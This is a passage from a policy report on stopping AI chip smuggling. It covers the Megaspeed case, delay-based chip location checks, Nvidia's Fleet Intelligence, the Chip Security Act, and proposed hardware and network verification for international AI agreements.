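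The inspector would also have needed to enter every hall and warehouse at short notice, open any box, and come back later. The landlord's electricity records would help show whether the chips were running. An AI data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so if the 50,000 missing chips were B200s, which draw about 1,000 watts each, running them would take roughly 100 megawatts. A hall drawing far less couldn't be running them all. Chips in boxes draw no power, so someone would still have to open the boxes to find them.

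A contract is probably the most practical source of these powers, since neither Nvidia nor a private auditor can enter a Malaysian warehouse without permission. Nvidia could require every buyer to accept inspections, and every reseller to pass that condition on. If a buyer refused, Nvidia and its resellers would all have to stop deliveries to it until the inspector was satisfied. If such a clause had been in force in June 2025, the $800 million of hardware that reached Megaspeed's subsidiary after the block would have been much harder to deliver.

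The inspector would also need a duty to report refusals and missing chips to BIS within days, including the number of chips involved. Such reports might have resolved much of the Megaspeed case by the summer of 2025. If the inspector had found every chip, Megaspeed would have had evidence to clear its name before it lost its landlord and its access to American chips. If thousands were missing, BIS would have had a firmer basis for blacklisting the company. Prosecutors would still have had to trace the missing chips to prove that they went to China.

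Reporting to BIS alone might not have been enough. BIS had suspected Megaspeed since 2024, and Nvidia knew that. If the delay came from inside the government, BIS might not have acted on another report either. The inspector should also report in confidence to someone outside the Commerce Department, perhaps a congressional committee. Criminal investigators may object because a leak could warn suspects, but Megaspeed would learn little from a leaked chip count.

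### Paying people to come forward

Warehouse workers, freight agents and accountants may know where the chips went without inspecting anything. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed unanimously in May 2026, would pay such people for original information that leads to a fine. The award would be 10% to 30% of what the government collects, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China Unanimously* (2026). If the government collected $100 million, the award would be $10 million to $30 million, enough to tempt a well-paid executive to come forward.

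BIS would have to set up a secure channel for reports, open a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days, and update the whistleblower every 30 days. These deadlines would make it harder for BIS to leave a case like Megaspeed's untouched. The bill would fund the programme from fines and appropriate no new money, so BIS might have to meet the deadlines with its existing staff. After the Senate vote, the bill still needed House approval and the president's signature.

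The bill also provides for confidentiality and protection from retaliation, but US law may be little help to a warehouse worker in Malaysia whose employer finds out. The reward depends on the government collecting a fine, so an informant who correctly identified a shell company that had moved thousands of chips could still receive nothing if the company had no money within reach of an American court.

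## Verifying where chips are after export

Visits like those Nvidia and BIS made to Megaspeed are slow, and their results start to go out of date when the inspectors leave. An inspector can also check a chip's location over the internet, every day if necessary, by timing how long the chip takes to answer a message. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to use its location software, and Congress is close to making location checks a condition of exporting AI chips.

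### Measuring distance by delay

Delay-based location verification is a way to check where exported chips are, and it relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Satellite navigation is of little use for this because GPS signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

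Suppose BIS wants to confirm that an accelerator is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and trusts a "landmark server" in nearby Singapore. The server sends the chip a long random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends the signature back. The server measures how long the reply takes and checks the signature against the chip's public key. Nobody can prepare the signature in advance, because the number is new each time, and another chip can't produce a valid signature because it has a different key.

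Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond. The message has to travel both ways, so:

greatest possible distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a signal from a server in Singapore reaches a chip and returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is about 2,000 km from Singapore, or on the Chinese mainland.

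The chip is usually much closer than the distance limit calculated from its reply time, because cables rarely run straight and routers take time to pass messages on. The chip also needs time to sign, and each millisecond it takes adds 100 km to the limit. A smuggler can slow a reply down but can't make it travel faster than light, so a chip in Shenzhen can't pass for one in Johor. Relaying the message through Johor doesn't help, because the chip in Shenzhen still has to receive and sign it.

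Radio signals are a partial exception, since they travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious inspector who suspected a private radio link would use that speed, which raises the maximum distance for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 km but still rules out Hainan.

A slow reply is harder to interpret. A 30-millisecond reply could come from a chip in southern China or from one in Johor on a congested network. The inspector can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, or add more landmark servers, since each server's reply time sets its own limit on how far away the chip can be. Places near a border need a server very close by. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that the chip is not in China, which is impossible if the chip takes two milliseconds to sign its reply.

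The equipment seems cheap. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the necessary firmware update might cost less than a million dollars and that the world would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. The servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, and the upper figure is about the price of 460 H200s. Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 using ordinary rented Google servers, which suggests that it works when the operator cooperates. The demonstration doesn't show how well the method would hold up against a smuggler with months to attack it.

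A quick reply shows only that the chip is within a certain distance. The reply from Johor would take the same time whether the tenant were a Malaysian hospital or a Chinese weapons laboratory working over the internet. An inspector needs the cloud company's customer records to learn who is using the chip. Learning what it is computing requires evidence about the workload, or on-chip limits on workloads of the kind proposed for international agreements.

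A chip in a box can't reply to a message. If BIS had sent messages to the 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count at Megaspeed, any that didn't reply could have been in a warehouse, behind a firewall or in Shanghai. Someone would still have had to visit, but BIS would have known which serial numbers to ask for.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, began mainly as a way to manage data centres. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 and made it generally available for free in May 2026. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to a technical post by Nvidia, the agent reads the GPUs' power consumption, temperature, usage and faults, and sends the readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The operator can see all its enrolled GPUs on one dashboard, grouped by site. The agent can't change anything on the server, and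 Nvidia has published its source code.

Fleet Intelligence also checks that GPUs are genuine. Every day, or whenever the operator asks, each GPU signs measurements of its own configuration. Another Nvidia service compares them with the values Nvidia expects and returns a pass or fail. Nvidia supports this check only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H100 and H200 belong to the older Hopper generation, so the tool lists them without this signed proof, although the H100 demonstration shows that these chips can sign.

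Nvidia has said less about how the tool determines a chip's location. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the time a chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers can indicate which country it is in. Nvidia's technical post mentions only grouping by site, and the site might be just a label the operator chose.

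In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, so companies have a strong reason to enrol. On 30 November, Nvidia announced a broader requirement for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. Those outside the United States will have to use the tool so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

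Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Bloomberg described the changes as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say how it will establish location in an audit. Nvidia also disclosed no penalty for a company that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

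Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is fewer than the roughly 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported. The requirement will increase that number, but it applies only to companies that rent out chips. A company like the alleged intermediary in the Super Micro case might not count as a neocloud, so it would not have to install the tool.

### Who checks the tool itself

Any programmer can read the agent's source code and confirm what it collects. But Nvidia, which sells the GPUs, also makes the keys, sets the expected values and runs the service that decides whether a GPU passes. Software has replaced the visiting staff, but this is still a second-party check. When a customer shows BIS a Fleet Intelligence report, the evidence comes from the customer's own servers through Nvidia's service, and both companies have an interest in a favorable audit.

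Nvidia is unlikely to falsify the results. A more likely problem is that the customer enrols only some of its servers, which would leave the same kind of gap as in Nvidia's count at Megaspeed. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer using the software, so it may not notice the gap.

The tool should work better against fake hardware. Prosecutors say the people in the Super Micro case used replica servers to deceive inspectors. A replica might fool someone walking past a rack, but it has no Nvidia key, so it can't sign anything.

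An independent tester could check how reliable the location reports are by enrolling a GPU in Malaysia, moving it to Thailand without telling Nvidia and seeing whether the report changes. The tester should also try running an altered copy of the agent, since the customer controls the server it runs on. An altered agent could report a false temperature but couldn't forge the chip's signature, so BIS would need to know which parts of a report the signature covers. Nvidia's announcement doesn't mention any such outside test.

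### Nvidia, BIS or an independent firm

Nvidia could start regular location checks soonest. It has the keys and much of the sales data, and it can refuse to supply a customer whose chips don't reply. But it would have the same conflict of interest as in its visits to Megaspeed, and Congress would have good reason to ask for an independent check.

BIS has no sales to lose and can punish exporters. Automatic checks would also suit it because it has few inspectors. But foreign governments, such as Malaysia's, might not want an American agency to have a daily record of every accelerator in their countries. BIS's slow response to Megaspeed also suggests that better information wouldn't guarantee faster action.

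An independent firm could report to both governments and would have no stake in the sale. It could afford the landmark servers if the think tank's estimate is even roughly right. But it would need the chips' public keys and serial numbers from Nvidia, and data centres would have to let its messages through. A law or a sales contract could require both. The firm couldn't fine anyone, so it would have to report failed checks to BIS.

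Several parties can test the same chip, so who runs the test matters less than who carries out a warehouse inspection. BIS, the Malaysian government and an independent firm could each run a server and time the same chip's responses within the same minute. If one of them reported a false result, the others could expose it. They would all still depend on the sellers to list honestly which chips should respond.

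The most promising arrangement is probably for chipmakers to hand over the keys and sales lists, an independent firm to run the regular checks, and BIS to investigate chips that fail. Nvidia's new requirement doesn't go this far, and the bill before Congress would allow it but not require it.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced a version in the U.S. House of Representatives that month, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House's July 2025 draft, *Chip Security Act* (2025), details the duties, though the final text may differ.

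Under the draft, the Commerce Department must require location verification for export-controlled AI chips before anyone exports them or transfers them within or between foreign countries. The draft appears to extend the department's deadline for introducing the requirement from 180 days to a year. The requirement applies when chips are exported or transferred, so chips already abroad could escape it if they stay with their current owners.

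Export licence holders must also promptly tell BIS if they receive credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, is with the wrong user, or has been tampered with. A duty like this might have made Nvidia report its suspicions about Megaspeed sooner. But a lawyer could argue that a customer's refusal to open some boxes isn't credible information about where the chips are.

The draft lets the department keep a register of each chip's location and current user, and require licence holders to supply the information. This could give an inspector the complete list that nobody seems to have had at Megaspeed.

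Exporters wouldn't have to use delay measurements. The draft also accepts periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, and certification by a company headquartered in the United States that keeps continuous and secure control of the chips. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns for the bill, argues that site audits protect customers whose computers are offline. But the draft doesn't require site auditors to be independent, and an American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could apparently certify its own chips. The Act could therefore produce first-, second- or third-party checks, depending on what the Commerce Department accepts.

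The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that delay measurement was the cheapest of the options, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. The same account describes it as the hardest option to evade.

The House committee handling the bill approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. By November the Senate had put it into its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chip exports. The Trump administration had discussed the three bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

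On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three bills in the final defence package. People familiar with the talks told Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that his was the last approval the bills needed from congressional leaders. As of 4 December Congress had neither released the package nor voted on it, so the Chip Security Act wasn't yet law. It will probably become law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland describes the current version as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests that exporters could still choose between the two.

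### Whether the technology works and is safe

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". An earlier letter from trade groups had asked for a full technical review before any law. The Center for AI Safety replies that prototypes already run on H100s. It also objects that the trade groups want the technology proven at global scale while opposing the law that would deploy it that widely.

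Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). He admits that they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm his account. But Nvidia has since announced that foreign neoclouds must use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence, so it can hardly claim that reporting a chip's location is infeasible. It is less clear whether the tool could stop a determined smuggler, and Nvidia declined to tell Reuters whether it could prevent smuggling.

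Nvidia's main public objection has been about security. In August 2025 it argued that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way into its chips (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Supporters answer that the bill requires neither. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the bill requires only a reliable way to confirm that chips go to their intended customers. A landmark server can time a chip's reply without having any control over the chip.

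The supporters are right about delay measurement, but the draft gives less protection than some of them suggest. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the draft bill as prohibiting features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. The July text states only that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Department to require such features, which is weaker than forbidding them. Any program that answers outside messages also gives hackers another target. This seems a modest risk for a cloud company already connected to the internet, and a company that isn't connected can avoid it by using a site audit instead.

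### Foreign trust and surveillance

Nvidia also fears losing customers abroad. According to Transformer, the company sees backdoors and location tracking as the same commercial problem because both reduce foreign buyers' trust in it. China's accusations over the H20 show that the fear is reasonable. Other governments could turn to Huawei if they came to see American chips as tools of American surveillance.

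The bill's sponsors hope for the opposite effect. Their draft says that better security could allow larger and faster shipments to more countries, and it would have the Commerce Department consider looser controls for chips with approved mechanisms. One reseller's reaction gives their argument some support. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which has customers in Malaysia, said his company would install Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approvals (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He also complained that the new US export rules burden honest customers and risk "vilifying an entire region". However, a foreign defence ministry may be much less willing to accept the tool than an American reseller that wants the sale.

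Chinese officials are the most prominent critics of tracking as a form of surveillance, but others share the concern. Delay measurement reveals fairly little, since it gives a distance without an exact address and doesn't expose the data on the chip. Fleet Intelligence collects much more. Its readings could show when a customer's chips are busy, and perhaps when the customer has started a large training run. BIS doesn't need readings such as temperature to confirm which country a GPU is in. Nvidia could reduce the intrusion by offering a version that sends only the signed reply, and the Commerce Department could limit who may see its register.

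### How much location checks would deter smugglers

When MIT Technology Review asked about tracking in October 2026, Nvidia called the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing power China already has, according to Infobae. Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power suggests otherwise. Nvidia was referring only to diversion that authorities and reporters had found, and the main argument for location checks is that much of the smuggling goes undetected. Autumn Dorsey makes this argument in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, which backs the bill.

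A better reason for doubt is that locating a chip doesn't recover it. Infobae notes that the Act would help officials locate chips but not disable them. A smuggler could also block the messages. A shell company that has delivered its chips to China may no longer exist when BIS asks why the messages aren't arriving, so the threat of losing its next licence would do little to deter it.

The checks should deter companies that intend to stay in business. A cloud company that needs new chips every year has a strong reason to keep its old ones responding to location checks, provided that Nvidia or BIS will actually cut off its supply if they stop. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told Transformer in 2025 that location verification makes sense only if the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and he doubted that it would for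 much longer. Congress now seems to care a good deal, but BIS would be responsible for enforcement.

Foster wants to go further with a bill he plans to introduce in 2027, which would require an advanced GPU to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. This could make smuggled chips much less useful and deter even a shell company's customers. But it would also come close to the kill switch that Nvidia says its chips should never have, and would make it much harder to persuade the Chinese or Malaysian government that the United States only wanted to know where the chips were.

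## Proposals for inspecting data centres under an international agreement

Researchers have tried to design inspections for agreements in which two rival states, such as the United States and China, limit what they do with AI although each expects the other to cheat. This is harder than checking the location of a cloud company's chips. A company that fails a check may lose its next delivery of chips, but a government with its own chip industry has less to lose and may treat any inspector as a spy.

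In these designs, the prover is the state under inspection and the verifier is the party that tests its claims. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes that the prover works with all its domestic companies to break the rules in secret, that the verifier wants to steal the prover's models and data, and that both have excellent hackers. Neither side trusts chips made by the other, so a signed report from an Nvidia GPU would be weak evidence in a dispute between the United States and China.

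### The two tasks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's work into two tasks. The first is to confirm that the prover uses its declared computing power as it claims. For example, an agreement might require states to test every large model for its ability to help build weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. The verifier would then have to check that the tested model is the one the prover trained and now runs, and that the results are genuine.

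The second task is to confirm that the prover has no undeclared computing. It could be running extra work in a declared data centre or operating secret ones. Baker and colleagues cover only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which leaves out most universities and small companies.

Hidden data centres may be a harder problem than declared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites and other methods can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100 equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. Smaller sites look much like other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents if it actively tried. The 10,000 figure rests on a single study of public satellite images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

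Sales records help to trace existing chips, but they have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. The 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count at Megaspeed would be enough for five sites of 10,000 chips each. An agreement that tracked every new chip from the factory would need only one search for older chips, at the start, but that search would have to be thorough.

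### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, so a state that evaded one would still face the others.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The chip logs its own activity | Each side must trust the chip's maker |
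| Network taps | Devices copy the data that passes between chips | Nobody has tested them against a hostile state |
| Analogue sensors | Meters measure physical signs such as power use | Linking the readings to a particular workload |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie convincingly |
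| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people could start soonest because they need no new technology. They could also fail together, since a state that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. Baker and colleagues say better lie detectors might help with interviews, but warn that governments could abuse them. The technical layers don't depend on people's willingness to speak up, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

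### A guarantee processor beside the chip

One technical proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes it as a "guarantee processor" attached to an AI chip, which produces verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the processor shares a sealed enclosure with the chip and monitors all the instructions and data that go in and out.

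The guarantee processor keeps a signed record to support claims about the past. It can count the operations used to train a model and store a hash of the training data. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody can work out the contents from the hash. The prover can therefore commit to a set of training data without showing it to anyone.

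The record can also help show that something did not happen, such as a cluster training another large model in March. The verifier adds up the operations in the declared work and compares the total with what the chips could have done in that time. If the declared work accounts for nearly all of that capacity, the chips had little left for other work.

For claims about the future, the guarantee processor stores a rule that both states have agreed on and blocks work that would break it. Unless someone had tampered with the processor, it would enforce a company's policy itself, whereas an auditor who reads the policy has to trust the company to follow it.

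Each state would worry about who built the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest adapting an existing security chip, designing a new one together, or using two chips. Adapting an existing chip would be quickest, but these chips' makers designed them for commercial customers, who face less dangerous attackers. In a joint design, each side would have to justify every choice, which would make a backdoor harder to insert unnoticed.

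In a two-processor design, each rival bloc would make one processor, and all data would pass through both. The device would lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one processor wouldn't be enough to compromise the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure, and one option is to put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

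An international body would have to approve the design, oversee production, and keep a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. It would also have to track the millions of powerful chips that have no guarantee processor, which is probably the proposal's biggest practical weakness for the next few years.

### One request in the low-trust design

Cankaya's 2026 design is meant to work with chips that data centres already have. It puts the monitoring equipment outside the servers and assumes that guards, cameras and inspectors control who enters the building. The only parts both states must trust are simple components with no computing logic, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

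Suppose a doctor in the prover's country asks a chatbot to explain a patient's blood test. The request reaches a group of monitored servers through an optical cable, and the answer returns through the same cable. A network tap on the cable receives a copy of all the traffic. It groups the data into blocks and calculates a hash of each block, without identifying which blocks contain the doctor's question.

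The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. Another splitter gives the prover a copy of this message, so the prover can calculate the hashes itself and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The prover keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and a list identifying each stretch of traffic.

Months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, including those that cover the doctor's request. It sends its choice through a one-way link into a sealed "auditing environment" inside the prover's data centre. The prover must then supply the original data, which at least three separate computer systems in the environment examine. The prover trusts one of these systems, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts a third.

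Each system first checks that the data matches the hashes. If the prover has changed a word of the doctor's question since that day, the hash will be different. The system then runs the same model on the same question to see whether it gets the same answer. It can use fast chips that it doesn't trust for this, because it withholds the recorded answer so that they can't copy it.

Finally, software in each system checks whether the work followed the agreement. It might check that the model was on an approved list and that nobody was using it for a banned purpose, such as fraud. The three systems compare their findings, and a result leaves the room only if the findings match. If nothing is wrong, the result can be as short as a list of the hashes that passed; otherwise, it can identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

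The verifier sees the hashes, when they arrived, the verdict and any general labels the prover chooses to share, such as "prompt completion". It could probably also estimate how much traffic the servers handle from the number of hashes. It never sees the doctor's question, the answer, the patient's results or the model.

If the prover can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the model gives a different answer the second time, or the three systems disagree, someone has to investigate.

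The verifier can check a random sample of requests instead of every one. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching a prover that misreports one record in a thousand. At a given rate of misreporting, the number of checks needed does not grow with the number of requests the data centre handles. The arithmetic and its assumptions are the same as for the laboratory tests of H200 shipments.

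A tap records only what crosses its cable. Cankaya suggests looking for other work inside the servers by filling their memory with random data and then asking for randomly chosen pieces of it. Quick, correct replies show that the random data is still there and has left no room for anything else. Checking the fast memory of a group of servers would interrupt normal work for tens of minutes, or for hours if the check included their disks.

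### What the prototypes have shown

Nobody appears to have built the whole system. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their version of the tap, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,600 times as much. The gap is less discouraging than it sounds, because they wrote the simulation in Python, a slow programming language, and another team has built a device that does part of the job at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a hardware demonstration to cost roughly a few months' pay for a small engineering team, plus a smaller sum for parts.

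Repeating a model's answer exactly is also difficult. AI chips round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. Cankaya has reproduced this rounding in software for Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The prover would have to record details such as how many requests the chip processed together. The largest models have far more parameters, and Cankaya hasn't yet made the software efficient.

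Zero-knowledge proofs might one day replace the sealed room. They let someone prove mathematically that they ran a calculation correctly without revealing the private data in it. Cankaya cites the system zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). At that speed, 3,000 proofs would take about 28 days on one chip, or one day on 28 chips. A state could afford that, but the proofs don't yet reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips, and zkLLM requires the prover to publish the model's general structure.

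### How long the technology would take

Ansari rates 20 ways to govern AI hardware by how close they are to being usable. Visits by inspectors and rough monitoring of power use are possible now. Chip registers and software that checks a chip's location by timing its replies need more engineering but no fundamental research. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) and reliable counting of operations on the chip still need research and development. Ansari considers a system in which several governments must cryptographically approve a training run to be speculative.

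Ansari cites an estimate that a feature for counting operations on the chip would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and 4 more years to be in enough chips, for a total of five and a half to eight years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by scientists who advise the UN but don't speak for it, reports even wider disagreement about checks built into hardware. The most optimistic experts expected production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

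Cankaya wants a system that states could install in weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. Nobody can test these targets without a working device, but existing splitters and taps should be quicker to install than a new generation of chips.

Delay could also make flexHEGs harder to introduce. Governments can influence how companies make advanced chips because so few factories produce them, but Ansari warns that this influence may not last. If China could make enough advanced chips of its own in eight years, nobody else could insist that those chips include a guarantee processor.

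### Why evidence of tampering may be enough

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that these mechanisms need strong protection against tampering, possibly even by states. Ansari thinks a chip that no state can tamper with is the wrong goal. A state has specialised laboratories and can keep a chip for as long as it likes, so its engineers will probably break into one eventually.

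Tampering with thousands of chips would be slow, expensive and hard to do without leaving a trace. Ansari therefore asks for chips that reveal tampering. Inspectors could examine a random sample in a laboratory, so a state would risk detection with every chip it altered. This would deter only a state that wants to stay in the agreement, because one that has decided to leave won't care what inspectors find.

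Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture a more serious threat from states, because every chip in a production run could have it and a laboratory might not find it, as with the H20. Cankaya's design needs more guards and equipment, but it seems the better answer to this problem because it does not rely on any single maker.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Proposals for such an agreement are usually modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Like nuclear material, AI chips are expensive, have both peaceful and military uses, and can be counted by inspectors. A register of chips would resemble the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material.

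In 1992, IAEA inspectors found physical evidence that North Korea had made a false declaration about its plutonium. The government had said it had separated a small amount on one occasion. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, and laboratories found from the particles that North Korea had separated plutonium several times.

The IAEA did not learn of Iraq's secret attempt to enrich uranium until after the 1991 Gulf War. Its inspectors had regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre and found the declared material in place, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings, some at the same site. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

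The Iraqi case is a warning about the second task, because even perfect checks on declared data centres would be of little use if the forbidden work were happening at an undeclared site nearby. The North Korean case is encouraging about the first task, but AI inspectors couldn't use the same method. Inspectors can find plutonium particles years later, whereas a chip that trained a forbidden model looks like any other. AI inspectors would need a record made at the time, which is why Cankaya wants taps running continuously. Taking away a state's chips would not remove its copies of a finished model.

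Detection didn't stop North Korea, which refused further inspections and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The IAEA can't shut down a reactor, and an AI agency that only reported violations would similarly depend on governments to respond.

Research on inspecting nuclear warheads may be a closer match for the sealed room. Engineers built devices that measured a warhead's radiation but showed the inspector only whether the warhead passed, to protect the secrets of its design. Cankaya cites two of these devices as precedents, but also notes that after three decades researchers had built electronics that both sides could trust only for extremely simple tasks. Judging whether someone has misused a chatbot is much more complicated than reading a radiation detector.

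### Who the verifier would be

Cankaya doesn't settle who the verifier would be or where it would be located. The rival state is the obvious candidate because it has the strongest reason to look for cheating. But it also has reasons to use inspections for spying and to exaggerate what it finds, so other countries might not believe its accusations.

A joint body with staff from both states would let each side watch the other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. A joint body could run these well enough while relations were good, but during a dispute, when its findings would matter most, it might be unable to reach any conclusion.

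An international agency would come closest to third-party oversight. Its members would include countries that own few chips, and its inspectors could gain experience over many years. But the largest AI powers would probably provide much of its money and expertise, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board says a third party that everyone trusts can be hard to find. The board sees this as a reason to prefer checks built into hardware, although somebody still has to approve the hardware and interpret the results.

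In Cankaya's sealed room, the rival state could run the verifier's system and an international agency could run the third system. All three systems must agree before a verdict leaves the room, so the prover's system could block a finding of guilt. Blocking it would trigger an investigation, which the agency would be better placed than the rival to lead. The agency's most important job might therefore be settling disputes, which depends more on having people both governments respect than on having fast computers.

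### Confidentiality

The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts, such as where a state's chips are and how many it has, could reveal strategic secrets. States could limit the detail they exchange, but they can't hide the size of a data centre from an inspector who has to confirm it.

The more sensitive secrets would be in the sealed room, where the verifier's system handles the prover's models and customers' data. Cankaya admits that leaking even a few bits of information there could matter, but replies that the room might need only three racks of servers, which guards can protect much more strictly than a whole data centre. This is reasonable for one room, but a large country might need such a room in each of its data centres, and a mistake in any of them could expose a model worth billions of dollars.

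### False alarms

A faulty memory chip and a deliberate lie can both produce a hash that doesn't match. If one honest record in 10,000 fails because of a technical fault, an honest state would have about a 27% chance of at least one failure in an audit of 3,200 records. The agreement wouldn't last long if the verifier treated every failure as a violation, but excusing them all would let a state cheat and blame the equipment.

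Cankaya proposes measuring the normal rate of faults before the agreement begins and settling in advance how much more the prover must reveal after each unexplained failure. That would help with occasional errors, but a government might still refuse the last step, in which investigators would presumably ask to see the original data. The agreement would have to specify how to treat a refusal. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume an uncooperative state has something to hide, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation.

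### Misuse by governments

O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use these mechanisms to increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. In Cankaya's design, the prover would keep a record of people's conversations with AI systems for as long as the agreement required, and new software could search old records. Cankaya sees this as an advantage because a cheat can't know what future software will look for. But people whose private information is in the records might object, such as a doctor's patient or a dissident who asked a chatbot for help with a leaflet.

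Systems in a sealed room can require both states to approve any software before it runs, which stops a rival state from searching the other's records freely. This wouldn't protect a dissident if both governments agreed to ban "subversive" uses of AI, or if the dissident's own government read the records it already kept. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to large-scale computing, but a popular chatbot runs at that scale, so its users would still be covered. A stronger safeguard would be a short, public list of banned uses that is hard to extend, along with a date for deleting the records.

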